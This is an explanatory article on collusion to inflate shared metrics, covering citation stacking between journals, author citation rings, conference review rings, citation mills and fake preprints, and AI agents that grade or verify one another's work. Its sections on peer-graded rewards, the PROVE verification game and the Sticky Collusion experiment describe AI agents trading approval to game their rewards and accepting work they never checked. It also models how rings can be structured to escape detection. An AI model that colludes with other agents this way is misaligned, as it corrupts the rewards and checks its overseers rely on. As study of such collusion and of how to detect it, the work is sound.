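# Collusion to inflate a shared metric: citation cartels, peer-review rings and groups of AI agents

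## Scores that agents give one another

Collusion to inflate a shared metric happens when agents raise one another's scores by trading approval instead of doing better work. Scientists, journals, conference authors and AI systems all receive scores that depend partly on whether their peers cite them, review them well or vote to accept their work, so a group of peers can push those scores up. Employers, funders and librarians rely on these scores because judging the work itself takes time and expertise.

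In 2016 Thomson Reuters, which then published the main ranking of scientific journals, suspended *Applied Clinical Informatics* from it. Another journal from the same publisher, *Methods of Information in Medicine*, had received 39% of its 2015 citations from the suspended journal, and 86% of those went to papers from the previous two years, the only papers that count towards the ranking. The publishing consultant Phil Davis, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen (2016), traced the pattern to four papers by two editors, each of whom held a post at one journal and a board seat at the other. The papers surveyed what the two journals had recently published and cited every article they surveyed. Davis thought this odd, since an author can describe a dataset of 70 articles without citing all 70. The publisher called the effect unintentional, which Davis did not dispute, and the editors apologised.

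Other cases differ in scale and setting but have the same parts. A *shared metric* is a score by which somebody judges many agents, and which the agents' behaviour towards each other helps to produce. An *endorsement* is any act by which one agent raises another's score. There may also be a *ring*, a group whose members endorse each other because of an understanding among them and not because of merit. A *citation cartel* is a ring of authors, editors or journals that trades citations. Thomson Reuters avoided that phrase, which implies intent, and used the term *citation stacking* instead. Clarivate, which now runs the ranking, still uses that term when one journal cites another at an unusually high rate, with the citations concentrated in the years that count towards the ranking.

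### How the scores are made

The simplest score is the citation count, the number of times other works refer to an author's papers. Every citation adds one to the count, wherever it comes from.

The h-index is harder to inflate than a total citation count. Hirsch (2005), in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, defined it as the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each. A scientist with five papers cited 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 times has an h of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations. A hundred more citations to the top paper would not change h, but one more to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise it to 5. Hirsch pointed out that self-citations therefore affect h much less than they affect the total, but also that anyone trying to raise h would target the papers just below the threshold.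 An ally could cite those same papers to raise a colleague's h.

For journals the main score is the Journal Impact Factor. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula, which for 2025 reads:

$$\text{JIF}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024}}{\text{number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

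The short window and the sometimes small denominator both matter for collusion. A 2025 citation to a 2020 paper falls outside the window and adds nothing, so anyone citing to raise the score will favour recent papers. If a journal has 50 articles and reviews in the window, one extra citation to them adds 0.02 to the score, and a survey article with 40 references to them adds 0.8.

At conferences, several reviewers score each paper, and the organisers accept papers roughly from the highest average down to a cutoff. A paper with scores of 5, 6 and 6 averages 5.7. If the cutoff is near 6, replacing the reviewer who gave the 5 with an ally who gives an 8 raises the average to 6.7, which is enough to get the paper accepted. Many conferences also let reviewers *bid* on the papers they would like to review. AAAI, an association that runs a large AI conference, wrote to its community about reports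 that authors were coordinating their bids for its 2027 meeting. It was concerned about *2-cycles*, in which two authors review each other's submissions.

An AI agent's score may be a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains it to increase. Developers usually compute the reward from a known answer or a separate judge's assessment, but it can also come from peers. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (2025) describes models that grade each other's answers between 0 and 1, with the average serving as the reward. If one of five graders raises its score from 0.4 to 0.9, the average rises by 0.1. *PROVE* (2026) sets up a game in which two agents exchange messages and then each accepts or rejects the other's work, with the reward depending on those verdicts. The rules allow an agent to accept only after it has received the other's complete log. If message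 limits prevent the agents from sending their complete logs, two accept verdicts mean that both agents approved work they had not seen.

### Rank and total

Inflating a metric can raise a member's rank at the expense of outsiders. Clarivate illustrates its quartiles with ten journals, two of which tie for third place with a score of 1.5, in the second quartile. If one of them rose to 1.6, it would tie with the journal in second place and enter the top quartile. A journal with 100 articles and reviews in the window would need at most ten extra citations to do this. The journal it had tied with would drop to fourth even though its own score stayed the same.

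Other inflation raises the *aggregate total*, the metric summed over a whole population, such as all the citations that a country's scientists receive or all the papers that a population of AI agents approves. It need not push any rival down a ranking. It harms those who rely on the total, such as a ministry that takes a rise to mean that its research is improving.

Trading citations can change the ranking, the total number of citations, or both. If an author replaces a reference to an outsider with one to an ally, the ally gains and the total stays the same. If the author adds a reference to the ally without removing another, the total grows as well. If everyone trades at the same rate, the ranking may barely change while the total rises, so a reader who checks only for suspicious changes in rank will miss the inflation.

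### What counts as collusion

Economists who study price-fixing call collusion *explicit* when the parties communicate an agreement and *tacit* when they coordinate without one, by reacting to each other. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes firms in a concentrated market that tacitly coordinate on higher prices. The same distinction applies to endorsements. Two editors who agree by email how often to cite each other collude explicitly, while two authors who have never spoken collude tacitly if each returns the other's citations and would stop if the other did.

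Identifying an agreement takes some care, even with a full transcript. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that give verdicts on each other's work, uses a language model to judge whether a conversation contains a deal. Two agents' promises to accept each other's work count as a deal only if the second promise responds to the first.

Tacit collusion involves no explicit agreement, and it can't be identified from the outcome alone. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion consists in how agents would react to a change in a rival's behavior. They copy a simulated market partway through a run, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compare the rival's next move with its move in the original. Two kinds of trained agent earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with copies of themselves, but one kind ignored the price cut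 while the other matched it. Matching made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

For endorsements, a working test has two parts, and collusion requires both:

1. The endorsement depends on getting one back, or on the recipient belonging to a particular group.
2. It raises the score without raising what the score stands for.

The first part concerns what the endorser would have done if the favour had stopped, or if a stranger had written the same paper. Tran and Yu set a stricter condition, because they also require the reaction to make cheating unprofitable. Applying the second part requires a view of what the score is for. Clarivate treats each citation as an acknowledgement of influence. A review score stands for a judgement of quality, and an accept verdict stands for a check that somebody carried out.

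Neither part of the definition is enough alone. A lazy reviewer who praises everything inflates scores but expects nothing in return. Two laboratories that promise to cite each other's datasets whenever they use them have made a conditional deal, but each citation still records real use. *Coercive citation*, in which an editor or reviewer makes publication depend on adding unnecessary references, meets the second part. It is a borderline case because the author gives in to pressure and gets no endorsement of the same kind in return. The two informatics journals seem to meet the second part, because listing articles as data points is little evidence of their influence. It is unclear whether they meet the first. The editors had close ties and the journals cited each other, but nothing that Davis reports shows that one set of citations depended on the other.

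### Three hard cases

The history of economics is a small field whose members must cite each other. In 2018 Clarivate suppressed the Impact Factors of three journals in the field because of one survey article in *History of Economic Ideas*. According to *Tipping the Scales* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018), also by Davis, 41 of the survey's 212 references were to the *Journal of the History of Economic Thought*. Those 41 citations raised that journal's Impact Factor from 0.510 to 1.347, compared with 0.490 the year before. Davis found no conflict of interest. The three journals had different publishers, no one who wrote the survey edited the journals that benefited, and the survey cited its own journal once.

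As far as anyone can tell, the first part of the test fails and this was not collusion. The second part is harder on the journals, because the score was misleading even if everyone acted in good faith. The field's interest in those papers had not nearly tripled, and the survey covered only papers recent enough to count toward the score. The effect depended largely on the journal's size. A review in a large cardiology journal made 261 such citations to the journal itself, but these were less than 2% of the citations behind its Impact Factor.

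Dense citing within a small field is normal. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, note that journals in one field normally form tight clusters, so they compare each group with a *null model*, a statistical estimate of how many citations its members would exchange if nobody colluded. An excess over that baseline is only a reason to look closer, and they list reciprocity between peers and geographical closeness among the innocent causes. A small field would become a ring if its members made a habit of padding the reference lists of insiders' papers and passing over equally relevant work because outsiders wrote it.

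The citations themselves can provide some evidence about padding. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) ranks groups of papers by how densely they cite one another and by how a software classifier labels the function of each citation. The top-ranked group, of 1,079 papers, had 254 times as many internal citations as expected. Of the internal citations that the classifier labelled, 64% counted as superficial. These figures are relevant to the second part of the test, but they cannot show whether anyone expected a favour in return.

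A laboratory that spent five years on one instrument will cite its own papers about it. Those citations pass the test easily, because a stranger using the instrument would cite the same papers. The laboratory may also add references that its work does not need, and whether that counts as collusion depends on whom one treats as the agent. If the laboratory has a single score, it is one agent gaming a metric. If each member has an h-index and the head expects them all to cite one another, the members form a citation ring. The same ambiguity arises with journals. Kojaku and colleagues found five engineering journals exchanging citations at an anomalous rate, and much of that exchange was one author citing their own work across the journals.

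Two friends who sincerely admire each other's papers may cite each other often and give each other high marks. If each would go on doing so after the other stopped, the first part fails and they are not colluding. Nobody can observe whether they would, and perhaps even the friends don't know, since people tend to think well of those who think well of them. A friendship can't be rerun with one move changed, as Tran and Yu can do with a market. The friends' marks may also be sincere but too high, which is a reason to keep them from reviewing each other even without accusing them of anything. AAAI takes roughly this approach. It accepts that 2-cycles can arise naturally in narrow specialities, but its assignment software will still suppress them, most strictly where both sides bid.

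### What collusion adds

Inflated scores are one example of a wider problem that two laws describe. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Both laws apply even when an agent acts alone, as when a journal cites itself.

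Authors cannot referee their own papers, and agents in a peer-verification game cannot accept their own work, so cheating on those metrics requires an accomplice or a false identity. Endorsements from others also look independent, so people trust them more than self-praise. Checks aimed at a single agent can miss this kind of collusion. Retraction Watch reports that several Brazilian editors arranged, from 2009, to publish articles full of references to each other's journals. Each article avoided citing the journal that printed it, and the scheme escaped the usual screening for self-citation until 2013, when Thomson Reuters began to look for bursts of citations between pairs of journals.

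Most journals on the official lists are still there for self-citation. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 for citing themselves and four, in two pairs, for stacking. Those counts don't show whether rings are rarer than self-citation or just harder to detect. Rings may be rarer partly because a journal can cite itself without anyone's cooperation, while a member of a ring relies on the others to cite it back.

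## Why trading endorsements pays, and when it stops paying

An endorsement usually requires little from the giver and can help the recipient a lot. A reference takes up one line of a paper, and enough of them can move a journal into a higher quartile. Two agents who swap endorsements can therefore both benefit, provided each can rely on the other to return the favor.

### What a ring can gain

A journal with 100 articles in the Impact Factor window and 200 citations to them this year has a score of 2.0. If a partner journal prints two survey papers that each cite 50 of those articles, the first journal gains 100 citations and its score rises to 3.0. The favour uses two slots in an issue of the partner journal, and the first journal can return it next year.

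For authors, suppose a ring has k members who each write p papers a year. If every paper cites each partner once, a member gains

$$p(k-1)$$

citations a year. With four papers each, a ring of five gives every member 16 extra citations and a ring of ten gives 36.

But reference lists have limited room, and nine irrelevant references in one paper would look odd. Suppose each paper has only r references to spare. Each member then gives pr citations a year and, if the ring shares them evenly, gets pr back, however large the ring is. With four papers a year and three spare references in each, a member gains 12 citations. That is six from each partner in a ring of three, but only one from each in a ring of 13. One citation a year between two people in the same field is unremarkable, so the larger ring is harder to see.

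Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, reach a different conclusion about size. They model researchers who trade favourable conference reviews, and in their model each extra partner adds another inflated review rather than sharing in a fixed number of them. Each review also becomes more likely to be detected as the number of partners rises. The expected penalty therefore grows faster than the gain, and the best number of partners in their calculations is between about five and nine. So growing helps a ring hide only if its members don't use the extra partners to trade more reviews. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, adds that a citation ring can be detected because its members return many citations and get few from outsiders, and that diluting this pattern takes more members.

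### Why anyone keeps the bargain

Economists and biologists study such exchanges with the donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) describe in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. In each round, a player can give up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. If both give, each ends up with b − c. If neither gives, both get nothing. If only one gives, that player loses c and the other gains b.

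In a single round, giving is a loss whatever the other player does, so neither gives. Xing and Brian prove the equivalent for traded reviews, however valuable an acceptance is, because the review a colluder writes doesn't affect the review their own paper receives. Valuing acceptance more makes people keener to agree to a trade but gives them no reason to honour it.

Repetition can supply that reason. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a member puts on the next round compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will last. Suppose that partners drop a cheat for good. A member who always delivers gets b − c in every round, worth

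$$(b-c)(1+d+d^2+\dots)=\frac{b-c}{1-d}$$

in total. A cheat takes b once and then gets nothing. Delivering is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{b-c}{1-d}\ \ge\ b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{c}{b}.$$

If a favour is worth ten times what the giver gives up to do it, d needs to be only 0.1. Two people who think they have a one-in-five chance of dealing with each other again could therefore sustain the exchange.

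People who already work together meet this condition most easily. *Reciprocity and success in academic careers* (2018), a study of 463,348 physics papers, points to an obvious incentive for scientists to exchange citations with their closest coauthors and collaborators. Collaborators expect to deal with each other for years, so d is high. They also work on related topics, so an extra reference rarely looks out of place and c stays low.

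Strangers need a substitute for that relationship. Xing and Brian found reviewers recruiting partners in public online groups. They explain that such bargains can last because authors see the reviews of their own papers, the major conferences have deadlines two to three months apart, and group members remember who kept their side. If members didn't remember, a reviewer who broke a bargain could find a new partner, and the threat of being dropped for good wouldn't deter anyone.

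More bargains become possible as c falls. Xing and Brian simulated 20,000 agents who differed in patience and in how much they valued an acceptance. When writing a convincing inflated review took effort equal to 40% of its value to the recipient, 68% of the agents could sustain collusion. When help from a language model reduced that effort to 8%, the share rose to 92%. The exact percentages depend on how patient the simulated agents were, but the direction of the change depends only on c/b.

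The condition also assumes that partners notice cheating at once. A reviewer who never gets the partner's paper may have broken the deal or may have asked for the paper and been unlucky. Suppose partners wait n rounds before they drop someone. A cheat then collects b for n rounds, and the condition becomes

$$d^{\,n}\ \ge\ \frac{c}{b}.$$

With c/b at 0.1, waiting three rounds raises the minimum d to 0.46, and waiting five raises it to 0.63. A ring has to forgive enough that accidents don't break it up, but not so much that it encourages members to cheat.

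### Detection and penalties

Now suppose that a member who delivers has a chance q per round of getting caught. This ends the exchange and brings a penalty F. The value V of staying in the ring is the gain from this round, minus the expected penalty, plus the value of continuing if nobody catches the member:

$$V=b-c-qF+(1-q)\,d\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{b-c-qF}{1-(1-q)d}.$$

A cheat takes b and delivers nothing, and so also escapes the risk of a penalty in that round. Requiring V to be at least b gives

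$$d\ \ge\ \frac{c+qF}{(1-q)\,b}.$$

With b = 1, c = 0.1, q = 0.02 and F = 10, the threshold is 0.3/0.98, or about 0.31, which is three times the threshold without detection. The threshold reaches 1 when F is 44, and above that no ring can last, however patient its members are.

An organiser can break up a ring even while collusion is still profitable, because the penalty only has to make collusion less profitable than cheating a partner. With these numbers, members gain on average as long as F is below 45, but if d is 0.5, the bargain fails once F passes 19.5.

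It also matters whom the penalty hits. If organisers punish people for receiving improper endorsements as well as for giving them, a cheat who has just accepted one runs the same risk as an honest partner in the ring. The condition then becomes

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{c}{(1-q)(b-qF)},$$

which is much easier for a ring to meet at moderate penalties:

| Penalty F | Minimum d if a cheat escapes the risk | Minimum d if a cheat also runs it |
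|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Xing and Brian make the assumption behind the middle column. In their model, a member who gets caught takes the penalty and carries on, so if bids cost nothing and every colluder gets the partner's paper, their condition is the one above without the factor 1 − q. At a 2% risk the difference is negligible.

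Xing and Brian also calculate the detection rate needed to end collusion. Their formula gives a threshold of 11.3% per review, but collusion broke down at 7.9% in their simulation, where colluders competed for the same reviewing slots and larger groups were easier to detect. They conclude that doubling a detector's accuracy has no effect if it still falls short of the threshold. This is right for any one pair, but in a population where people differ in patience, a better detector should still deter the least patient.

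The risk of detection may also change over time. Hinloopen's *Cartel stability with time-dependent detection probabilities* shows that a price-fixing cartel is stable only if the chance of detection is low enough in every period, not just on average. If members know that one future round will be too risky, they expect the exchange to stop there, so nobody has a reason to give endorsements in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. An announced audit could have this effect, at least on people who think that far ahead.

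These conditions determine whether a ring can last once it exists. To start one, somebody has to approach a potential partner, who may report them. In Xing and Brian's model, the approach is worth making if the chance that the other person is willing is at least L/(V + L), where L is the loss from being reported. With d at 0.9 and the other numbers as before, V is about 5.9. If L is 10, the first mover needs to be about 63% sure that the other person is willing.

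### Weighting endorsements by standing

One possible remedy is to give more weight to endorsements from agents with high standing, as PageRank does, the algorithm Brin and Page designed to rank web pages. It models a reader who follows a random link from each page with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends on it, so a link from a popular page counts for more than one from an obscure page.

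Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best a spammer can do against this algorithm. The spammer sets up k boosting pages that link only to one target page, and the target links back to them. Let λ be the score that arrives through links from outside and N the number of pages on the web. The boosting pages together hold αp₀ from the target's links and k(1 − α)/N from random jumps, so the target's score p₀ satisfies

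$$p_0=\alpha\lambda+\alpha\left[\alpha p_0+\frac{k(1-\alpha)}{N}\right]+\frac{1-\alpha}{N},$$

and therefore

$$p_0=\frac{1}{1-\alpha^2}\left[\alpha\lambda+\frac{(1-\alpha)(\alpha k+1)}{N}\right].$$

A reader who reaches the target returns to it two clicks later with probability α². Counting all the repeat visits multiplies the score the target receives by 1/(1 − α²), which is about 3.6 when α is 0.85. Random jumps first reduce the incoming score from λ to αλ, so each unit of λ adds about 3.1 to the target's score.

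A farm can raise its target's score even without outside links. With 100 boosting pages and λ = 0, the target scores 46.5/N, compared with 0.15/N for a page with no incoming links. Random jumps give every page a small score, including pages the spammer has just created, and the farm concentrates those scores on the target.

Two spammers with 100 boosting pages each can raise their targets' scores by linking the targets to each other and removing the targets' links back to the boosting pages. Each target's score then rises from 46.5/N to 86/N. The two farms' combined score stays the same, but more of it goes to the targets, which are the pages the spammers want people to find.

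The choice of partners matters more under a weighted score than under a plain citation count, where a ring can use anyone with a reference list. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compared ten farms ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages. When every target linked to every other, all ten gained, the smallest farm most. When the targets formed a circle and each linked only to the next, the largest farm did worse than it would have alone. Members of a fully linked alliance should admit a newcomer only if its farm is slightly larger than their average.

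The multiplier shrinks quickly when links leave the farm. If a share s of each page's links stays inside, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − α²s²). It is 1.22 with half the links inside and 1.007 with a tenth. A scientific paper has to cite plenty of outside work, so if citations were weighted by standing, an ordinary citation ring would gain little from the loop itself, though its members would still gain from each direct citation by a prominent ally.

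Fake identities are a deeper problem. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (2018) proves that any ranking that does not start from some trusted pages can be freely manipulated. Suppose a spammer copies the entire web. A ranking based on links alone cannot distinguish the original from the copy. One of the two must receive at least half of the total score, and it could be the spammer's copy.

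Their remedy is to send the random jumps only to trusted pages, so that a spammer has to get links from pages that already have standing. This works against invented pages, but much less well against a ring of respected scientists, who already have that standing and can trade endorsements with each other.

### Who loses

In a ranking, collusion hurts people outside the ring whose work is close to the cutoff. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions at which 5% of the reviewers colluded. The colluders' most effective strategy displaced 70 honest papers but lowered the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002 standard deviations. The papers that got in were almost as good as the ones they displaced, so readers lost very little, and the harm fell on the researchers whose papers were displaced.

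Ring members can lose too, because each incurs c even when everyone trades and the ranking barely changes. Nobody wants to stop first, because they would fall behind.

Inflating an aggregate total harms different people, namely the funders who rely on it and any outside group competing for the same money. This probably makes detection less likely, because members of a group that funders judge by its total have no reason to complain, unlike an author who loses a conference place.

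### Reputation, conscience and sincere belief

The values of b, c, d, q and F above are illustrative. Xing and Brian could not find public data on how much reviewers value an acceptance, how patient they are or how severe the sanctions would be, so they tried a range of values for each.

Reputation and conscience can each work for or against a ring. Public exposure can damage a career well beyond the official penalty, which raises F. Within the ring, a good name attracts partners and gives members more to lose by cheating. A reviewer who hates writing dishonest reviews has a higher c, and if c exceeds b, the trade isn't worthwhile however patient the reviewer is. The same person may also hate breaking a promise, and so could deliver even in a final round, when the model predicts cheating.

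Sincere belief in a partner's work changes the analysis more. Someone who would have cited the paper anyway gives up nothing by citing it, so c is zero and the condition holds for any d. The model therefore predicts the same steady exchange between two sincere admirers as in a ring. Treating both alike has a drawback because, as Prost warns, a system that ignores judgements from within a group throws away expertise.

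## Citation cartels among journals and authors

Anyone who controls a reference list can trade citations. An editor can publish a survey that cites many of a partner journal's articles, and a group of authors can agree to cite one another. A citation seller can write papers solely to cite buyers' work.

### Journal stacking

In journal stacking, journal A publishes a review article or an editorial with dozens of references to papers that journal B published in the previous two years. Only citations to papers from those two years count towards B's Impact Factor. None of the references counts as self-citation, and B can publish a survey that cites A in return.

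B's gain depends on the share s of its counted citations that comes from A. Those citations multiply B's score by

$$\frac{1}{1-s},$$

so supplying a fifth of the citations raises the score by 25%. A case that drew attention in 2011 was of this size. Kojaku and colleagues report that two papers, published in different journals, raised a third journal's Impact Factor by 25%.

Kojaku and colleagues also found a comparable effect among 17 anthropology journals in 2018. Two review papers cited the group 233 times, and 230 of those citations were to papers from the two years that count toward the Impact Factor. Without those two papers, four of the journals would have had Impact Factors more than 26% lower. An honest review of the past two years' anthropology could produce the same figures, and the team does not call the group a cartel.

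A few people can carry out citation stacking. Kojaku and colleagues examined 159 groups of journals that exchanged unusually many citations but had not been suspended. In 93 of them, a single paper or a single author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group. In another 26, at least two journals shared an editorial board member.

Citing another journal does not raise a journal's own score, so shared editors may explain why some journals do it. If one person or publisher has a stake in both journals, the arrangement doesn't depend on trusting a partner to return the citations. When the journals have different editors, those editors have to trust each other, as the Brazilian editors did until Thomson Reuters sanctioned their journals in 2013.

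### Author rings

Authors can trade citations without an editor's help. Suppose ten researchers in one speciality agree to cite a few of each other's recent papers in every new paper they write. The references are on topic and spread across many journals, so no pair of journals stands out. If the members want to reach a citation threshold, they can all cite the same few papers.

Clarivate's annual list of Highly Cited Researchers is based on papers that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year, and universities advertise the names on it. Mathematics was an easy target because it is a small field whose papers receive few citations, so a modest number of coordinated citations could lift a paper into the top 1%. Clarivate dropped the field from the list in 2023.

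Mathematics has since returned, with stricter screening of researchers. According to Retraction Watch, Clarivate used to apply its removal criteria by hand to particular regions or disciplines, and now applies them more widely. The criteria include excessive self-citation, retractions over integrity concerns and extremely high output. Clarivate (2026) says its filters address anomalous citation patterns, among other problems.

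The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, an agricultural research organisation, reports that Clarivate excluded a record 2,400 researchers from one recent list, up from 500 in 2022. This figure is not a count of ring members, because the filters also catch people who cite only themselves or publish a great deal. Clarivate did not accuse the excluded researchers of misconduct.

A single paper's references can be lopsided enough to reveal manipulation, though not who arranged it. Retraction Watch describes an article in *AIP Advances* on the design of a firefighting motorcycle. Of its 64 references, 53 were to one researcher. After an anonymous reader alerted the journal, it first found fault with six other citations and did not acknowledge a problem with the 53. The publisher decided to retract the article only after Retraction Watch asked about it.

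Conference organisers are also well placed to collect citations. Solal Pirelli, a doctoral student in Switzerland, blogged about a series of conferences whose proceedings had cited one of their chairs heavily, often in questionable ways. The chair, who had 6,082 citations and an h-index of 38 on Google Scholar, sued Pirelli. No one can tell from a citation count whether the authors had a deal with the chair, felt pressure to cite him or had some other reason.

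### Clarivate's suppressions

When Clarivate finds that anomalous citations have seriously distorted a journal's score, it can *suppress* the journal, which means that it withholds the Impact Factor from that year's release. Retraction Watch (2024) and Retraction Watch (2025) give these totals:

| Release | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33, for self-citation |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
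| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20, of which 4 for stacking |

Clarivate (2026) announced the June 2026 release, with metrics for 22,643 journals, without giving a number of suppressions.

Clarivate attributes the 2024 jump in suppressed journals to its wider coverage. That year it added about 7,200 journals from two indexes, one for the arts and humanities and one, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, for newer or less established titles. This accounts for much of the increase but probably not all of it. The Zhongnan University of Economics and Law Library (2025) counted 11 journals from the emerging-sources index among the 20 suppressed in 2025. The other nine were in Clarivate's long-standing science index, and they alone are more than twice the total for 2023.

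That remainder supports few conclusions. The 2020 total was higher than any since, although Clarivate covered fewer journals then. Kojaku and colleagues noted in 2021 that Clarivate had published some of its criteria but not its precise method, so outsiders can't easily tell a change in journals' behaviour from a change in the screening. The numbers are also very small, since 20 of the 22,249 journals in the 2025 release is about one in 1,100.

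The proportion of suspended journals that were involved in citation stacking, where journals exchange too many citations with each other, has changed little. Kojaku and colleagues counted 227 journals suspended between 2007 and 2019, about a quarter of them for stacking. In 2025 the proportion was a fifth.

A suppressed journal loses its Impact Factor, its five-year Impact Factor and its Immediacy Index, a measure of how quickly its papers are cited. It stays in the Web of Science, Clarivate's citation database, though it may face a review. It can regain its Impact Factor the next year, but until then it may receive fewer submissions, because many institutions judge researchers by the Impact Factors of the journals they publish in. Suppression also hurts authors who have already published in the journal, including those who had no part in the citations that led to it.

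Suspension seems to change behaviour. Kojaku and colleagues' method detected seven suspended groups in at least two separate years before their suspension, but none more than a year after it.

Clarivate usually suppresses both journals in a stacking pair. According to Clarivate, in one 2025 pair Wiley's *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations counted in the Impact Factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, a journal from a small Iranian publisher, raising that score by 20%. In the second pair, Springer's *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the counted citations of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, raising that journal's score by 45%. Both donor journals lost their Impact Factors, although the citations they gave had not raised their own scores.

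Elsevier objected in 2024 after Clarivate suppressed *Resources Policy* for citing two small journals. The journal's publisher, Catherine Liu, conceded that the citations had substantially boosted the two journals, but said they made up only 0.6% of the references in *Resources Policy*. That is a weak defence, because a tiny share of a large journal's references can be a large share of the citations a small journal receives. The small share does explain how an honest editor might overlook them. Suppressing the donor gives editors a reason to check where their references go, which is a different purpose from removing a recipient's misleading number.

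Journals that receive the citations have a better complaint, since they can't stop others from citing them. The *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* lost its score in 2024 after 46% of its citations came from a single journal, *Optik*. Its editor, Rostyslav Vlokh, denied any influence at *Optik* and pointed out that many authors had made the citations. He also said the journal could neither prove nor disprove stacking.

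As a heavier sanction, Clarivate can stop indexing a journal's new papers while it investigates. It did this to the very large journal *Heliyon* in September 2024. *Heliyon* later reported that its problems included citation manipulation and compromised peer review. Retraction Watch reports that the journal retracted more than 650 papers before Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026.

In its 2025 release, Clarivate stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers when calculating the scores (Clarivate, 2025). If a publisher retracts a stacking article before Clarivate calculates that year's scores, the article's citations don't count toward anyone's score.

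### The Elsevier finance journals

In the week before Christmas 2025, Elsevier retracted 12 papers by Brian Lucey, a finance professor at Trinity College Dublin. They had appeared in three journals where he held senior editorial posts: *Finance Research Letters*, the *International Review of Financial Analysis* and the *International Review of Economics & Finance*. One of the papers, on cryptocurrencies, had 707 citations. According to the notices, Elsevier retracted every paper because Lucey had overseen the review and made the final decision on work he had co-written (Retraction Watch, 2026).

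The notices contain no accusation that Lucey traded citations. He accepts that he made the decisions but says this isn't enough to justify retraction. He and his co-authors have complained to the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct. He argued that its guidelines allow retraction only when the science is wrong, but they also allow it when somebody has compromised the review process. He supplied a list of 240 articles that editors had published in their own journals. However, publishing in one's own journal is different from ruling on one's own paper, and the list included editorials, which editors normally write.

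Two finance professors, Carol Alexander and Douglas Cumming, made the allegation of stacking in a study first posted in December 2024. The study concerns a group of Elsevier finance journals that Lucey helped to coordinate. When one of these journals rejects a manuscript, it can suggest transferring it to another in the group, which saves the author from submitting again. Alexander and Cumming argued that this system might make citation stacking easier and that their analysis was consistent with a citation ring involving editors. Lucey and several fellow editors posted a rebuttal, and he told Retraction Watch that most of the study's claims were wrong.

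The dispute then involved Elsevier, which owns both the journals and SSRN, the preprint server that hosted the study. In February 2025 SSRN attached a note about concerns over the study's data and interpretation. Cumming (2026) replies that reviewers examined those concerns over four rounds before the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, another Elsevier title, accepted the study in April 2026. He also complains that the note was still there in June.

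Acceptance makes the statistical findings more credible but doesn't establish that the editors had an agreement. A transfer system could raise citations between its journals even without an agreement. Authors often add references to the journal they hope will publish them, and a manuscript that moves to a sister journal keeps those references.

Lucey and a close collaborator, Samuel Vigne, no longer edit for Elsevier. Cumming says both were removed, Lucey in October 2025 and Vigne that December. Lucey says he and Elsevier parted by mutual agreement, and that Elsevier's stated reason for wanting to end the relationship was his decision to publish his own work in the journals. Elsevier has declined to discuss editors' contracts while its investigations continue. The public evidence so far proves a conflict of interest, but the statistical case for a ring is disputed.

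### Citation mills

A *citation mill* produces papers for the citations in their reference lists. Its operator needs a text that looks like research, somewhere to publish it without much checking, and an index that counts whatever appears there. Preprint servers post papers before peer review, and Google Scholar counts citations from them. Rew's (2025) survey of citation manipulation in *The Complex Universe of Citation Data* covers both the sale of citations and the misuse of preprint servers.

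A customer who pays a mill money doesn't have to cite anyone in return, so there is no pattern of mutual citation to find. A mill that sells to strangers is therefore not strictly a ring, although it inflates the same scores.

A network of fake preprints that came to light in early 2026 has most of these features. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, opened a paper that had recently cited her and recognised it as a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, the copy read as if someone had asked a language model only to rephrase the original. Its six listed authors did not exist, although three had the real authors' universities as affiliations. Many of its references were unrelated to its subject.

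Yuze Hao of the Inner Mongolia University in China gained the most from those references. Liebel looked at one of Hao's most cited works, a conference submission from 2025 that already had 91 citations. Only four came from papers published by the two main professional societies in computing, and the rest came from preprint servers. Liebel found 15 fake papers on SSRN that cited the submission, and he quickly traced them to the originals by searching for technical terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. SSRN has since removed all 15. On another server, arXiv, he opened every paper that supposedly cited Hao and found that none did.

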